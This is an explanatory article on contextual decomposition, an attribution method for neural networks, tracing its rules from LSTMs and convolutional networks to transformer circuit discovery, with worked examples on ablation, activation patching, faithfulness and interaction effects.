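# Contextual decomposition and the attribution of neural network behaviour to interacting components

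## Components, circuits and interactions

Contextual decomposition estimates how much of a neural network's output comes from a chosen group of its inputs or internal parts. It splits every intermediate number in the network into a share that comes from the chosen group and a remainder, and carries both forward to the output. Its inventors first used it, in 2018, to score phrases in networks that process text one word at a time. In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) adapted it to transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and used it to look for the internal parts that produce a given behaviour. This search is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a trained network computes in terms of its parts.

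Contextual decomposition is one of many methods that produce attribution scores, numbers representing how much a part of the input or of the network contributed to an output. If a method ranks twenty parts highest, it is unclear whether those twenty produce the behaviour, because the parts of a network often duplicate or depend on one another. This raises the question of when a group of components can be said to have caused a behaviour.

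### Inside a transformer

The smallest unit of a neural network is the neuron. It multiplies each input number by a learned weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation, a term researchers also use for the outputs of larger parts. Neurons that process the same input in parallel form a layer, whose output serves as input to later layers.

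A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts by looking up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, the token's embedding. The text then passes through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron or MLP, a small network of neurons that works on each token's vector separately. Neither overwrites what came before. Both add their output to a running sum, the residual stream, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write for block i as

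r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

where r⁽⁰⁾ is the embedding, a⁽ⁱ⁾ the attention output and m⁽ⁱ⁾ the MLP output. After the last block the model converts the residual stream into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it as the next token.

An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head computes a query vector for the current token, and a key vector and a value vector for that token and every earlier one. It compares the query with each key, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted sum of the values. A head "attends" to a token when that token's weight is large. Textbooks describe the layer as joining the outputs of all heads and multiplying them by one matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer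 Circuits* that this is the same as running each head on its own and adding each result to the residual stream.

The output of an attention head or an MLP layer is one term in a sum, so an experimenter can replace it with another. Heads and layers of this kind are called components. A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with their connections, that researchers propose as the source of a given behaviour. Some researchers use smaller components, as Arora and colleagues do when they build circuits from single MLP neurons.

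### A worked-out case: Mary, John and the apple

Most of this literature returns to a circuit from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, on a task they named indirect object identification. The model has to continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the last clause.

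Wang and colleagues scored the model mainly by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences built from templates, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. On a single sentence, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The logit difference is a lenient measure because it ignores every other word the model might produce. The right name received a probability of only 49% on average, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which counts each prompt as right or wrong, reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model.

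A model can solve the task by listing the names, removing the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that together do roughly this, and sorted them into seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | At "went", copy in information about the token before it, the first "John" |
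| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went", using what the previous-token heads left there, and give the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At "to", attend to the second "John" and lower the name movers' attention to John (S stands for subject) |
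| Name movers | 3 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | At "to", attend to a name and lower its score |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Do not normally move the name to the output, but take over when an experimenter removes the name movers |

The evidence for these labels is uneven. It is good for the name movers, which placed 0.59 of their attention on the right name on average. When Wang and colleagues computed what these heads would write if they attended fully to a given name, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The evidence for the S-inhibition heads comes from a direct intervention, in which replacing their signal with the signal from the same sentence containing three random names shifted the name movers' attention back towards the first "John". The purpose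 of the negative name movers is a guess (they may hedge against confident mistakes), and Wang and colleagues say they skipped some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads for lack of time.

The circuit also contains no MLPs, and Wang and colleagues left all of the model's MLPs running throughout. Removing any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of these later MLPs at once destroyed the model's ability to do the task. The 26 heads are therefore the attention part of a larger mechanism, and any causal claim about them assumes that the rest of it is in place.

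### Removing and replacing components

Ablation means replacing a component's output and observing what happens to the answer. The result depends on the replacement.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones as a constant offset, which zeroing also removes. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a dataset. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that the replacement still carries the information that a name belongs in this place, but not which name. Resample ablation uses the component's output on one other input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives the usual argument for it, that zeros and averages both push the network too far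 from activations that could occur.

Resample ablation is a case of activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, lay out as a recipe. Take two similar prompts on which the model behaves differently. Run the model on one of them and store its activations. Run it on the other, overwrite a chosen component's activation with the stored one, let the rest of the computation proceed, and measure how the output has moved. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the effect of patching a component a, for an output measure m, as

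m(x_clean | do(a = a_patch)) − m(x_clean)

where "do" marks that the experimenter sets the value instead of letting the network compute it.

Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. If the prompts differ only in the names, patching will find a component that represents which names appear, but miss one that represents only that the answer should be a name. The results also depend on the direction of patching. Patching from the corrupted prompt into the clean run ("noising") shows which activations are necessary to maintain the behaviour, because replacing them breaks it. Patching from the clean prompt into the corrupted run ("denoising") shows which activations are sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

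### Faithfulness and knockout

To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate many components at once. They can ablate everything outside the circuit or the circuit itself.

Faithfulness comes from ablating everything outside. In the form that Marks and colleagues use, it is

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is a measure of performance averaged over a dataset, such as the logit difference. The full model scores m(M), the model with only the circuit C intact scores m(C), and the model with every component ablated scores m(∅). Suppose the full model scores 4, the circuit alone 3.4 and the fully ablated model 1. Faithfulness is then (3.4 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.8, so the circuit keeps 80% of the performance that is lost when every component is ablated. A faithfulness of 1 is ideal. Hsu and colleagues note that it can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out components that push the model away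 from the right answer can score higher than the full model.

Knockout is the loss of performance when the circuit is ablated and the rest of the network keeps running. Marks and colleagues, and later Arora and colleagues, instead apply the same formula to the performance that remains after the knockout. They call the result completeness, and its ideal value is 0.

Faithfulness bears on whether a circuit's components are sufficient for the model's behaviour, and knockout bears on whether they are necessary. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) build separate statistical tests on the two. They call the knockout-based one a test of "partial necessity", since removing a circuit may impair a model without making it fail completely.

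Some terms in the original papers can be confusing. Wang and colleagues use "knockout" for any ablation, and they measure faithfulness as the plain gap between the model's logit difference and the circuit's. For their circuit of 26 heads, the gap was 0.46 and the model's logit difference was 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of it.

### Interaction

Both scores apply to the circuit as a whole. Most attribution methods go further and give each component its own number, which works well only if the components' effects are additive.

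Take two parts, A and B. Write Y(A, B) for the output when both work, Y(A) and Y(B) for the output when only the named part works, and Y(∅) for the output when neither does. The interaction between them is

I(A, B) = Y(A, B) − Y(A) − Y(B) + Y(∅)

The interaction between A and B is how much more A contributes when B is present than when B is absent. A positive value means that the parts depend on each other, and a negative value means that they duplicate each other. The table shows the interaction for parts that are either on or off. The AND and OR columns follow the ordinary logical rules. In the third column, the two contributions add. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call this an ADDER gate in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*.

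| | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with both parts | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Output with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Output with B only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Output with neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Interaction** | **+1** | **−1** | **0** |
| Cost of removing A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cost of removing B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cost of removing both | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Under AND, removing A costs 1, removing B costs 1, and removing both also costs 1. Anyone who adds up the single-part scores arrives at 2 for an output that was never higher than 1. Under OR, removing either part costs nothing, because the other still produces the output, yet removing both costs everything. Single-part scores overcount in the first case and come to zero in the second. In general the cost of removing both equals the sum of the single costs minus the interaction. (Some authors define interaction on these costs instead of on the outputs, which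 reverses the sign for a pair. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, do so.)

The zeros under OR are the more troublesome error, because a part with no connection to the output would also score zero. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup component and an irrelevant one can have the same activation, gradient (the output's sensitivity to small changes in the component) and single-ablation effect, so no score built from those measurements on the intact model can distinguish them.

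The results reverse if neither part works at the start. Restoring A alone then has no effect under AND but fully restores the output under OR. Heimersheim and Nanda use the two gates to explain why noising (corrupting a component in a clean run) finds both inputs of an AND and neither input of an OR, while denoising (restoring a component in a corrupted run) does the opposite. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the gap between the two measurements is exactly the interaction between the component and the rest of the model. This gap can be large in GPT-2 small. Restoring the name mover 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) in a corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, while corrupting it in a clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.294. The head ranks first in the model by denoising and twelfth by noising.

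Components interact even though their outputs are all added into one stream, because the downstream computation applies nonlinear functions to the sum. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the interactions vanish where that computation is linear apart from a constant.

Gates also show how a circuit can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a proposed circuit contains only A. If A and B form an OR, the circuit is perfectly faithful, but knocking it out has no effect. If they form an AND, knocking it out eliminates the behaviour, but its faithfulness is zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that a search for the smallest faithful circuit will keep only one branch of every OR, and a search for the smallest circuit with a full knockout will keep only one branch of every AND. Running both tests reveals the missing branch. But a circuit containing both A and B passes both tests perfectly whichever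 gate they form, so the tests don't show how A and B interact. Finding that out requires testing subsets of the circuit, and a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets.

It is clearer what a group of components caused than what each member caused. A and B together caused the output under either gate. Each was necessary but not sufficient under AND, and sufficient but not necessary under OR, so dividing the credit between them requires a rule for the part that belongs to both. Contextual decomposition needs such a rule wherever a network multiplies activations together, as an attention head does with its queries and keys, because when each activation is split into two shares, the product includes terms that combine one share with the other.

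## Contextual decomposition in recurrent and convolutional networks

*Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduced contextual decomposition for networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. The method scores phrases as well as single words, because in a phrase like "not very good" one word reverses the effect of the others, and a list of word scores cannot show that. It leaves the network and its input unchanged.

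### How an LSTM processes a sentence

The networks were long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs. An LSTM is recurrent, meaning it applies the same computation to each word in turn and carries forward a summary of the earlier words. The summary consists of a cell state vector c, which serves as memory, and a hidden state vector h, which is the output at each word. For word number t, with embedding xₜ, the network computes six vectors.

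| Vector | Equation | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | fₜ = σ(W_f xₜ + V_f hₜ₋₁ + b_f) | How much of each number in memory to keep |
| Input gate | iₜ = σ(W_i xₜ + V_i hₜ₋₁ + b_i) | How much of each new number to let in |
| Output gate | oₜ = σ(W_o xₜ + V_o hₜ₋₁ + b_o) | How much of each number in memory to put out |
| Candidate | gₜ = tanh(W_g xₜ + V_g hₜ₋₁ + b_g) | New content for the memory |
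| Cell state | cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ | Old memory kept, plus new content let in |
| Hidden state | hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ) | The output at this word |

The matrices W and V hold learned weights, and each b is a bias, a learned constant. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1. The symbol ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication of two vectors. Both states start at zero. After the last word, number T, the network multiplies h_T by one more matrix, W, to get a logit for each class.

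Contextual decomposition writes both states as sums:

hₜ = βₜ + γₜ and cₜ = βᶜₜ + γᶜₜ

The relevant part β is what the phrase contributes by itself. The irrelevant part γ is everything else, including whatever the phrase contributes jointly with other words. At the end of the sentence the logits are Wβ_T + Wγ_T, and Wβ_T is the phrase's score. Murdoch and colleagues interpret this score like a logistic regression coefficient, since it also adds to the logits.

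Multiplying by a matrix preserves the split, because V(β + γ) = Vβ + Vγ, but the nonlinear functions and the products between gates do not, so each needs a rule for splitting its output.

### Dividing a nonlinear function

Because tanh is nonlinear, tanh(y₁ + y₂) does not generally equal tanh(y₁) + tanh(y₂). One way to divide tanh(y₁ + y₂) between its two inputs is to add them one at a time and credit each with the change it makes, but the credit then depends on the order. For example, tanh(2 − 1) = 0.762. If the 2 comes first, it receives tanh(2) = 0.964, and the −1 receives the decrease from 0.964 to 0.762, which is −0.202. If the −1 comes first, it receives tanh(−1) = −0.762, and the 2 receives the increase from −0.762 to 0.762, which is 1.523.

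The words, states and biases inside a gate have no natural order, so Murdoch and colleagues average over all orders. For two inputs, the share of y₁ is

L(y₁) = ½[tanh(y₁) − tanh(0)] + ½[tanh(y₁ + y₂) − tanh(y₂)]

In the example, the 2 receives 1.244 and the −1 receives −0.482, which add up to 0.762. This step is called linearisation, although L is a nonlinear function. It is the same calculation as the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. An LSTM gate has at most four inputs (the current word, the relevant and irrelevant parts of the previous hidden state, and the bias), so there are at most 24 orders to average. Individual shares can look odd, such as the 1.244 in the example, which is larger than any value tanh can produce.

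The same method works for the sigmoid, but because σ(0) is ½, the changes add up to ½ less than the gate's value, and that ½ has to be assigned to one of the inputs. Murdoch and colleagues report better results when they put the bias first in every order. The bias's share can then be σ(b), which includes the missing ½, and the other inputs divide the rest of the gate's value.

### Dividing a product

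Suppose two activations each equal 2, and in each of them 1 comes from the phrase and 1 from elsewhere. Their product is

(1 + 1)(1 + 1) = 4

Expanding the product gives four terms, each equal to 1. One is β times β, from the phrase alone, and one is γ times γ, from everything else. The other two are cross-terms, which multiply a β by a γ. Murdoch and colleagues assign the cross-terms to γ, so the phrase receives 1 and the rest receives 3.

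An LSTM's memory update contains two such products. Once linearisation has turned the forget gate into a sum of four shares, the product fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ expands, for a word inside the phrase, into

relevant: [L(W_f xₜ) + L(V_f βₜ₋₁) + L(b_f)] ⊙ βᶜₜ₋₁

irrelevant: L(V_f γₜ₋₁) ⊙ βᶜₜ₋₁ + fₜ ⊙ γᶜₜ₋₁

The bias counts as neutral here, so its product with a share from the phrase belongs to the phrase. The other product, iₜ ⊙ gₜ, has four shares on each side and so 16 terms. The eight that involve only the phrase, or the phrase and one bias, go to β. The seven that contain an irrelevant share go to γ, as does the product of the two biases. For a word outside the phrase, every term containing xₜ also goes to γ. These rules keep β at zero until the phrase begins.

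Adding the two relevant pieces gives βᶜₜ, and adding the two irrelevant pieces gives γᶜₜ. The last step divides tanh(cₜ) by linearisation and multiplies both shares by the output gate:

βₜ = oₜ ⊙ L(βᶜₜ) and γₜ = oₜ ⊙ L(γᶜₜ)

Murdoch and colleagues divided the forget gate but not the output gate, because they found that dividing the output gate did not improve the results.

Products that combine "not" with "good" count as relevant when the chosen group is the phrase "not good", but are cross-terms when it is either word alone. The phrase's score can therefore differ from the sum of its words' scores, and the difference indicates how the network combines the words. Researchers still decompose LSTMs one cell at a time. *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* (2026) works backwards from the output and writes relevance as a product with one factor per cell,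 whereas contextual decomposition carries a sum forwards.

### Rules for linear, ReLU and pooling layers

*Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) extended the method to other architectures, especially convolutional networks that classify images, where the chosen group of inputs is a patch of pixels. A convolutional network slides small sets of weights across the image, passes the results through a nonlinear function and, at some layers, keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood (max-pooling).

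In a linear or convolutional layer, the weights act on β and γ separately, and only the bias needs a rule. Singh and colleagues divide it in proportion to the size of the two results:

β′ = Wβ + b · |Wβ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

γ′ = Wγ + b · |Wγ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

If Wβ is 3, Wγ is −1 and the bias is 2, the group receives 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 and the rest receives −1 + 0.5 = −0.5. These sum to the layer's output, 4.

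The usual nonlinear function in these networks is the ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Here Singh and colleagues drop the averaging over orders. The group receives what the function would produce from β alone, and γ takes up the difference:

β′ = ReLU(β)

γ′ = ReLU(β + γ) − ReLU(β)

With β = 2 and γ = −3, the neuron's input is −1 and its output is 0, but the rule passes on 2 for the group and −2 for the rest. The rule also never passes on a negative β. With β = −1 and γ = 3, the neuron's output is 2, one less than it would have been without the group, but the rule assigns the group 0.

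For max-pooling, the method finds the position with the largest total activation and copies β and γ from it. Suppose one position has β = 5 and γ = −4, and its neighbour has β = 0 and γ = 2. The totals are 1 and 2, so the method copies the neighbour's values and drops the group's contribution of 5. A full decomposition takes about as much computation as running the network once. However, each type of layer needs its own rule, and according to the notes to the official code on GitHub, users with custom layers may have to write a function for them.

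Singh and colleagues began with rules closer to the original ones. Godin, Demuynck and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Character-Aware Neural Networks for Word-Level Prediction*, independently developed a similar version for convolutional networks that predict a word's grammatical features from its letters. Their version assigns the bias to γ and averages the ReLU over all orders. With β = 2 and γ = −3, averaging gives the group 1 and the rest −1, half the size of the shares above. On deep networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Singh and colleagues' first version gave unrealistically large scores to regions that should not have mattered. Dividing the bias reduced the noise in the heat maps, and the new ReLU rule removed the extreme scores. The two changes made little difference on smaller networks. The reason for preferring the new rules is therefore that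 their heat maps looked more sensible, which is weak evidence if the network uses regions that people would not expect.

The new rules also resemble ablation. In a network with only linear layers and ReLUs, and no biases, β at each layer is exactly what the network would compute if every input outside the group were zero. The score of a patch is then the network's output for that patch on a blank background. Biases and max-pooling make the two methods give different results. On an ImageNet network, Singh and colleagues found that the two methods produced similar activations in early layers and visibly different ones in later layers.

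### Building a hierarchy of groups

A score for any group leaves open which groups to examine. A 20-word sentence contains 210 unbroken phrases, and an image contains far too many patches to test one by one. Singh and colleagues therefore search for groups with a procedure they call agglomerative contextual decomposition:

1. Score every single word or pixel and put them all in a queue, ordered by score.
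2. Take the top of the queue, using a percentile cut-off (90 for text, 95 for images), and add those groups to the hierarchy.
3. Extend each of these groups by one adjacent word or pixel in every possible way. Put each extended group in the queue, ranked by its score minus the score of the group it grew from.
4. Repeat from step 2. For text, stop when the hierarchy covers every word. For images, stop after a fixed number of rounds and merge the remaining groups one at a time.

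For ImageNet photographs, Singh and colleagues started from blocks of 14 by 14 pixels to save computation. The result is a tree with a score at each node. For "not very good", the tree would show "very" and "good" joining into a strongly positive phrase, and "not" making the whole phrase negative. In one review that an LSTM had wrongly classified as positive, "a great ensemble cast" had a positive score and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" had a negative one. The total became positive only when the two were joined, so they concluded that the network had learned to combine them incorrectly.

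The ranking score in step 3 combines the interaction with the added word's own contribution, because it subtracts the old group's score but not the added word's. A strongly positive word can therefore rank at the top without interacting with its neighbours. Singh, Ha and Yu (2021), in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, define the interaction score as the combined group's score minus those of "the original groups". Subtracting the scores of both the old group and the added word would remove this problem. The search is also greedy. If two patches matter only in combination, neither scores highly alone, and an image search that stops early may never form a group containing both.

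The procedure works with any method that can score a group, not just contextual decomposition. Singh and colleagues ran it with ablation scores for comparison.

### An exact sum and an uncertain division

Under each of these rules, β and γ add up to the layer's output. If this holds at every layer, it holds for the whole network. Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMS Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, checked this in an LSTM language model and found that the two parts reproduced the logits with an average relative error below 0.00001. The sum is exact in theory, so this is probably rounding error. But they point out that the figure does not measure errors in how the method divides credit between the phrase and its interactions with other words.

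The exact sum is a weak guarantee, because anyone can choose β freely and define γ as the rest. In the product (1 + 1)(1 + 1), all three of these divisions add up to 4:

| Where the cross-terms go | β | γ | What β measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to γ | 1 | 3 | The gain from adding the group when nothing else is present |
| Half to each | 2 | 2 | The average of that gain and the loss below |
| All to β | 3 | 1 | The loss from removing the group when everything else is present |

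The cross-terms are the interaction between the group and the rest, which the interaction formula gives as 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2. Assigning them all to γ credits the group only with what it can do alone, while assigning them all to β credits it with everything that depends on it. Denoising and noising differ in the same way in patching experiments. An analyst cannot determine from the arithmetic which of the two values to report.

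Researchers can measure errors in how a method divides credit only when they know the correct division. Godin and colleagues created such a case by adding an artificial character to the front of every singular word in a Spanish dataset and to none of the plural ones. A network trained on these words classified the singular ones perfectly, and contextual decomposition gave the artificial character the highest score in all of them. When the character was equally common in both classes, its contribution became irrelevant. These results are good evidence that the method finds a single decisive input. The experiment does not test how the method divides credit between inputs that work together, because the artificial character was enough by itself to identify a singular word.

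β changes with the surrounding words even though the cross-terms go to γ, so it is not quite the contribution made "solely" by the phrase, as Murdoch and colleagues describe it. One reason is the averaging in the linearisation. In tanh(2 − 1) the 2 received 1.244. If the context supplies +1 instead of −1, the same 2 receives only 0.599, because tanh is already close to its maximum. The other reason is the undivided output gate, which depends on every word so far. A phrase's contribution to the hidden state is nine times as large when the gate is 0.9 as when it is 0.1, even if other words set the gate. The rules for convolutional networks avoid the averaging, but β still depends on the context through the bias, which they divide according to the size of Wγ, and through the choice of the winning position in max-pooling.

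### Choosing which cross-terms count

In *Analysing Neural Language Models*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) let the analyst decide which interactions belong to β. They studied how a two-layer LSTM, trained on Wikipedia to predict the next word, chooses between singular and plural verbs. In "The boys near the car greet", the verb has to agree with "boys", not "car".

The original rule handles such sentences badly. Whether the verb is singular or plural depends only on the subject, but the words in between help determine, through the gates, when that information is used. Each time a later word acts on the memory of the subject, it produces a cross-term, which the original rule does not attribute to the subject. Suppose the forget gate is 0.9, with 0.6 from the subject and the bias and 0.3 from later words. After five words the memory still holds 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the subject's original content,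 but the rule credits the subject with 0.6⁵, or 8%.

Jumelet and colleagues first add the current word to β or γ, which leaves 15 terms in the memory update. The original rule assigns five of them to β. Jumelet and colleagues also assign β the terms in which a gate's irrelevant share multiplies content from the phrase, so in the example above the subject keeps the full 59%. They leave out the reverse case, in which the phrase acts through a gate on content from another word. They also count the product of two biases as relevant when the current word is in the phrase. Finally, they divide the output gate, and β keeps only the portions that come from the phrase and the bias.

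Changing the set of terms changes what the score measures. When the set followed the biases instead of any word, the score favoured the correct verb in 97.3% of simple sentences with a singular subject, but in only 32.7% of those with a plural subject. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the network predicts a singular verb by default and a plural one only with evidence from the subject. The plural verbs in these tests were over five times as frequent in the training text as the singular ones, so the default does not simply reflect the more common form.

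They also object to putting the bias first in every order, because its share then does not depend on the size of the other inputs, which makes it relatively large. They average over all orders instead. They noticed how much this choice matters only after the paper had gone through review, and published both sets of results. On simple sentences with a singular subject, where the full network is always right, the subject's share favours the correct verb 100% of the time with the bias first and 73.3% with all orders. Excluding every interaction with a bias changes these figures to 7.7% and 69.7%. Leaving out the output layer's own bias raises the two all-orders figures to 91.3% and 86.3%. Under both versions, singular verbs depend more on the biases than plural verbs do, so the main conclusion holds. But the two versions give different results for how far a singular subject determines its verb,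 although they decompose the same network on the same sentences and both add up exactly.

### Sampling over contexts

Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, try to remove the context from β altogether. They argue that a phrase should receive the same score in every sentence that contains it, a property they call context independence. To measure what combining two phrases adds, an analyst has to subtract what each contributes by itself, and a score that already reflects the neighbouring phrase does not isolate that contribution. They show that neither the original rules nor those of Singh and colleagues produce context-independent scores.

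Their alternative replaces the words around the phrase with other plausible words and averages the result. They train a separate language model on the same data, use it to sample new neighbours for the phrase, and run the network on each new sentence. Let h be the input that a nonlinear function σ receives in one of these runs. The phrase's share after the function is

β′ = average of [σ(h) − σ(h − β)]

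The main experiments used 20 sampled contexts, replacing up to ten neighbouring words. Suppose the phrase contributes 2 to the input of a tanh, and three sampled contexts contribute −1, 0 and +1. Removing the 2 lowers the output by 1.523, 0.964 and 0.233, so the phrase receives the average, 0.907, whatever the original context contributed.

Jin and colleagues treat products in the same way. They compare the full product with the product of the irrelevant shares alone, averaged over contexts:

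β′ = average of [(β₁ + γ₁) ⊙ (β₂ + γ₂) − γ₁ ⊙ γ₂]

This assigns every cross-term to the phrase, whereas the original rule assigned it none. In (1 + 1)(1 + 1), if every sampled context supplies the same 1s, the phrase now receives 3 instead of 1. The sampled scores agreed better with human labels and with the word weights of a simple linear model, but the new method both introduced sampling and reassigned the cross-terms, so the improvement cannot be credited to the sampling alone.

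The scores are also not fully independent of context, because words beyond the ten-word window stay unchanged and the scores depend on which contexts the language model assigns high probability. Using real contexts from the training data would avoid the need for a language model, but most long phrases occur there too rarely.

A more basic objection is that averaging over contexts shifts the task to explaining a model's general behaviour. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this, although they argue that it also helps to explain individual predictions. The average can mislead someone who wants to know what produced one particular output. If the context in that sentence contributed +1, removing the phrase would have lowered the tanh by 0.233, about a quarter of the phrase's average score of 0.907.

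## Contextual decomposition inside transformers

Hsu and colleagues' contextual decomposition for transformers (CD-T) starts from a component inside the network, whereas the original method started from words or pixels. CD-T splits the output of one attention head and carries both parts forward to the logits or to another head. The size of β there indicates how much the first head contributes, and CD-T searches over these scores to assemble a circuit.

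Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2024) presented the first version of CD-T in July 2024, in *Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers*, and applied it to a model that classifies pathology reports. By the final version of March 2025, Hsu and colleagues had changed the paper's title, the attention rule, the score and the search, and had switched to GPT-2 small.

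### Splitting a head's output

When the chosen group is a phrase, the embeddings of its words are β and all other embeddings are γ. A head's output has no such ready-made division, so the analyst has to decide what counts as its contribution. Hsu and colleagues use its deviation from the head's average:

β = a(x) − μ and γ = μ

Here a(x) is the head's output on input x, and μ is its mean output over a reference dataset. If one number in the output is 5 on x and averages 4 over the dataset, β is 1 and γ is 4. β is therefore the part that mean ablation would remove. Everything else in the residual stream, including the outputs of all other heads, starts as γ. Earlier layers need no decomposition because the head cannot affect them.

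If the rest of the network consisted only of linear layers without biases, β at the output would equal the change that mean ablation produces. The two differ wherever the network applies a nonlinear function or multiplies activations together, so what the score means depends on the decomposition's rules for those steps.

### The attention equations

A later attention head computes its queries, keys and values from the split residual stream. For these linear steps, Hsu and colleagues adopt the existing rule that divides the bias in proportion to the two parts. The remaining steps need new rules.

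| Step | Relevant part | Irrelevant part |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | β_scores = β_query · β_key / √d | (β_query + γ_query) · (β_key + γ_key) / √d − β_scores |
| Weights | β_weights = softmax(β_scores) | softmax(β_scores + γ_scores) − β_weights |
| Weighted sum | β_sum = β_weights · β_value | (β_weights + γ_weights) · (β_value + γ_value) − β_sum |

The constant d is the length of a key vector. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that add up to one. In models such as GPT-2, a mask first excludes later tokens. The linear rule then carries the weighted sum through the head's output matrix. Kersten, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method*, had already used the same softmax rule to score words in a recurrent network with a single attention head.

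Each γ is the full value minus β, so the two parts always sum exactly to that value. Both products follow the original rule and assign every cross-term to γ.

Under the softmax rule, the full weights sum to one, and so do the β weights, because they are also the output of a softmax. The γ weights must therefore sum to zero. Suppose a head can attend to two tokens, with full scores of 3 and 0, of which the source head contributes 1 and 0. The full weights are 0.953 and 0.047, the β weights are 0.731 and 0.269, and the γ weights are 0.222 and −0.222. The γ weights are a correction that moves attention between tokens, starting from the pattern that β would produce alone, so they cannot be read as the rest of the network's attention to each token.

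The β weights still sum to one when the source head contributes nothing to the scores, so they are not a share of the attention either. All β scores are then zero, and the softmax spreads the weight evenly over the visible tokens. Suppose a target head has ten visible tokens, and attends to "Mary" with weight 0.6 and to "walk" with weight 0.02. One source head adds 2 to a number in the value vector at "Mary", another adds 2 at "walk", and neither changes the queries or keys. Removing the first would lower the target's output by 1.2, and removing the second would lower it by 0.04. The equations credit each with 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, because the target's preference for "Mary" comes entirely from γ.

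The first version did not have this problem because Hsu and colleagues left the attention weights whole and split only the values, which gives 1.2 and 0.04 in this example. They chose this rule because it was easier to implement and produced reliable decompositions, but it ignores any effect the source head has on where the target attends.

The final equations split the weights, but they still miss much of that effect. In the indirect-object circuit, the S-inhibition heads write at "to", the last token, and lower the name movers' attention to "John". Information in GPT-2 never flows back to earlier tokens, so the keys and values at "Mary" and "John" contain no β from these heads. The attention score between the query at "to" and the key at "John" changes only through a cross-term, which the equations assign to γ. The values that the name movers collect from the two names are also γ. The only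 β that reaches a name mover's output comes from the value vector at "to". Hsu and colleagues still recover three of the four S-inhibition heads when they score heads against the name movers at that token, but by the published equations their score cannot measure the shift in attention that Wang and colleagues demonstrated by intervention. Scoring heads against the name movers' query vectors would come closer to measuring that shift. Hsu and colleagues tried queries, keys and values as targets and found similar patterns, possibly because CD-T passes relevance on from these vectors to the head's output.

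### MLPs and layer normalisation

The split also has to pass through the MLPs. For a ReLU, Hsu and colleagues averaged over both orders in the first version of their paper. The final version refers readers to Murdoch and colleagues and to Singh and colleagues, who give different rules for such functions. The final version's general principle, that β should collect the terms that depend only on β, fits Singh and colleagues' rule. Either rule can also apply to the GELU, the smooth relative of the ReLU that GPT-2 uses.

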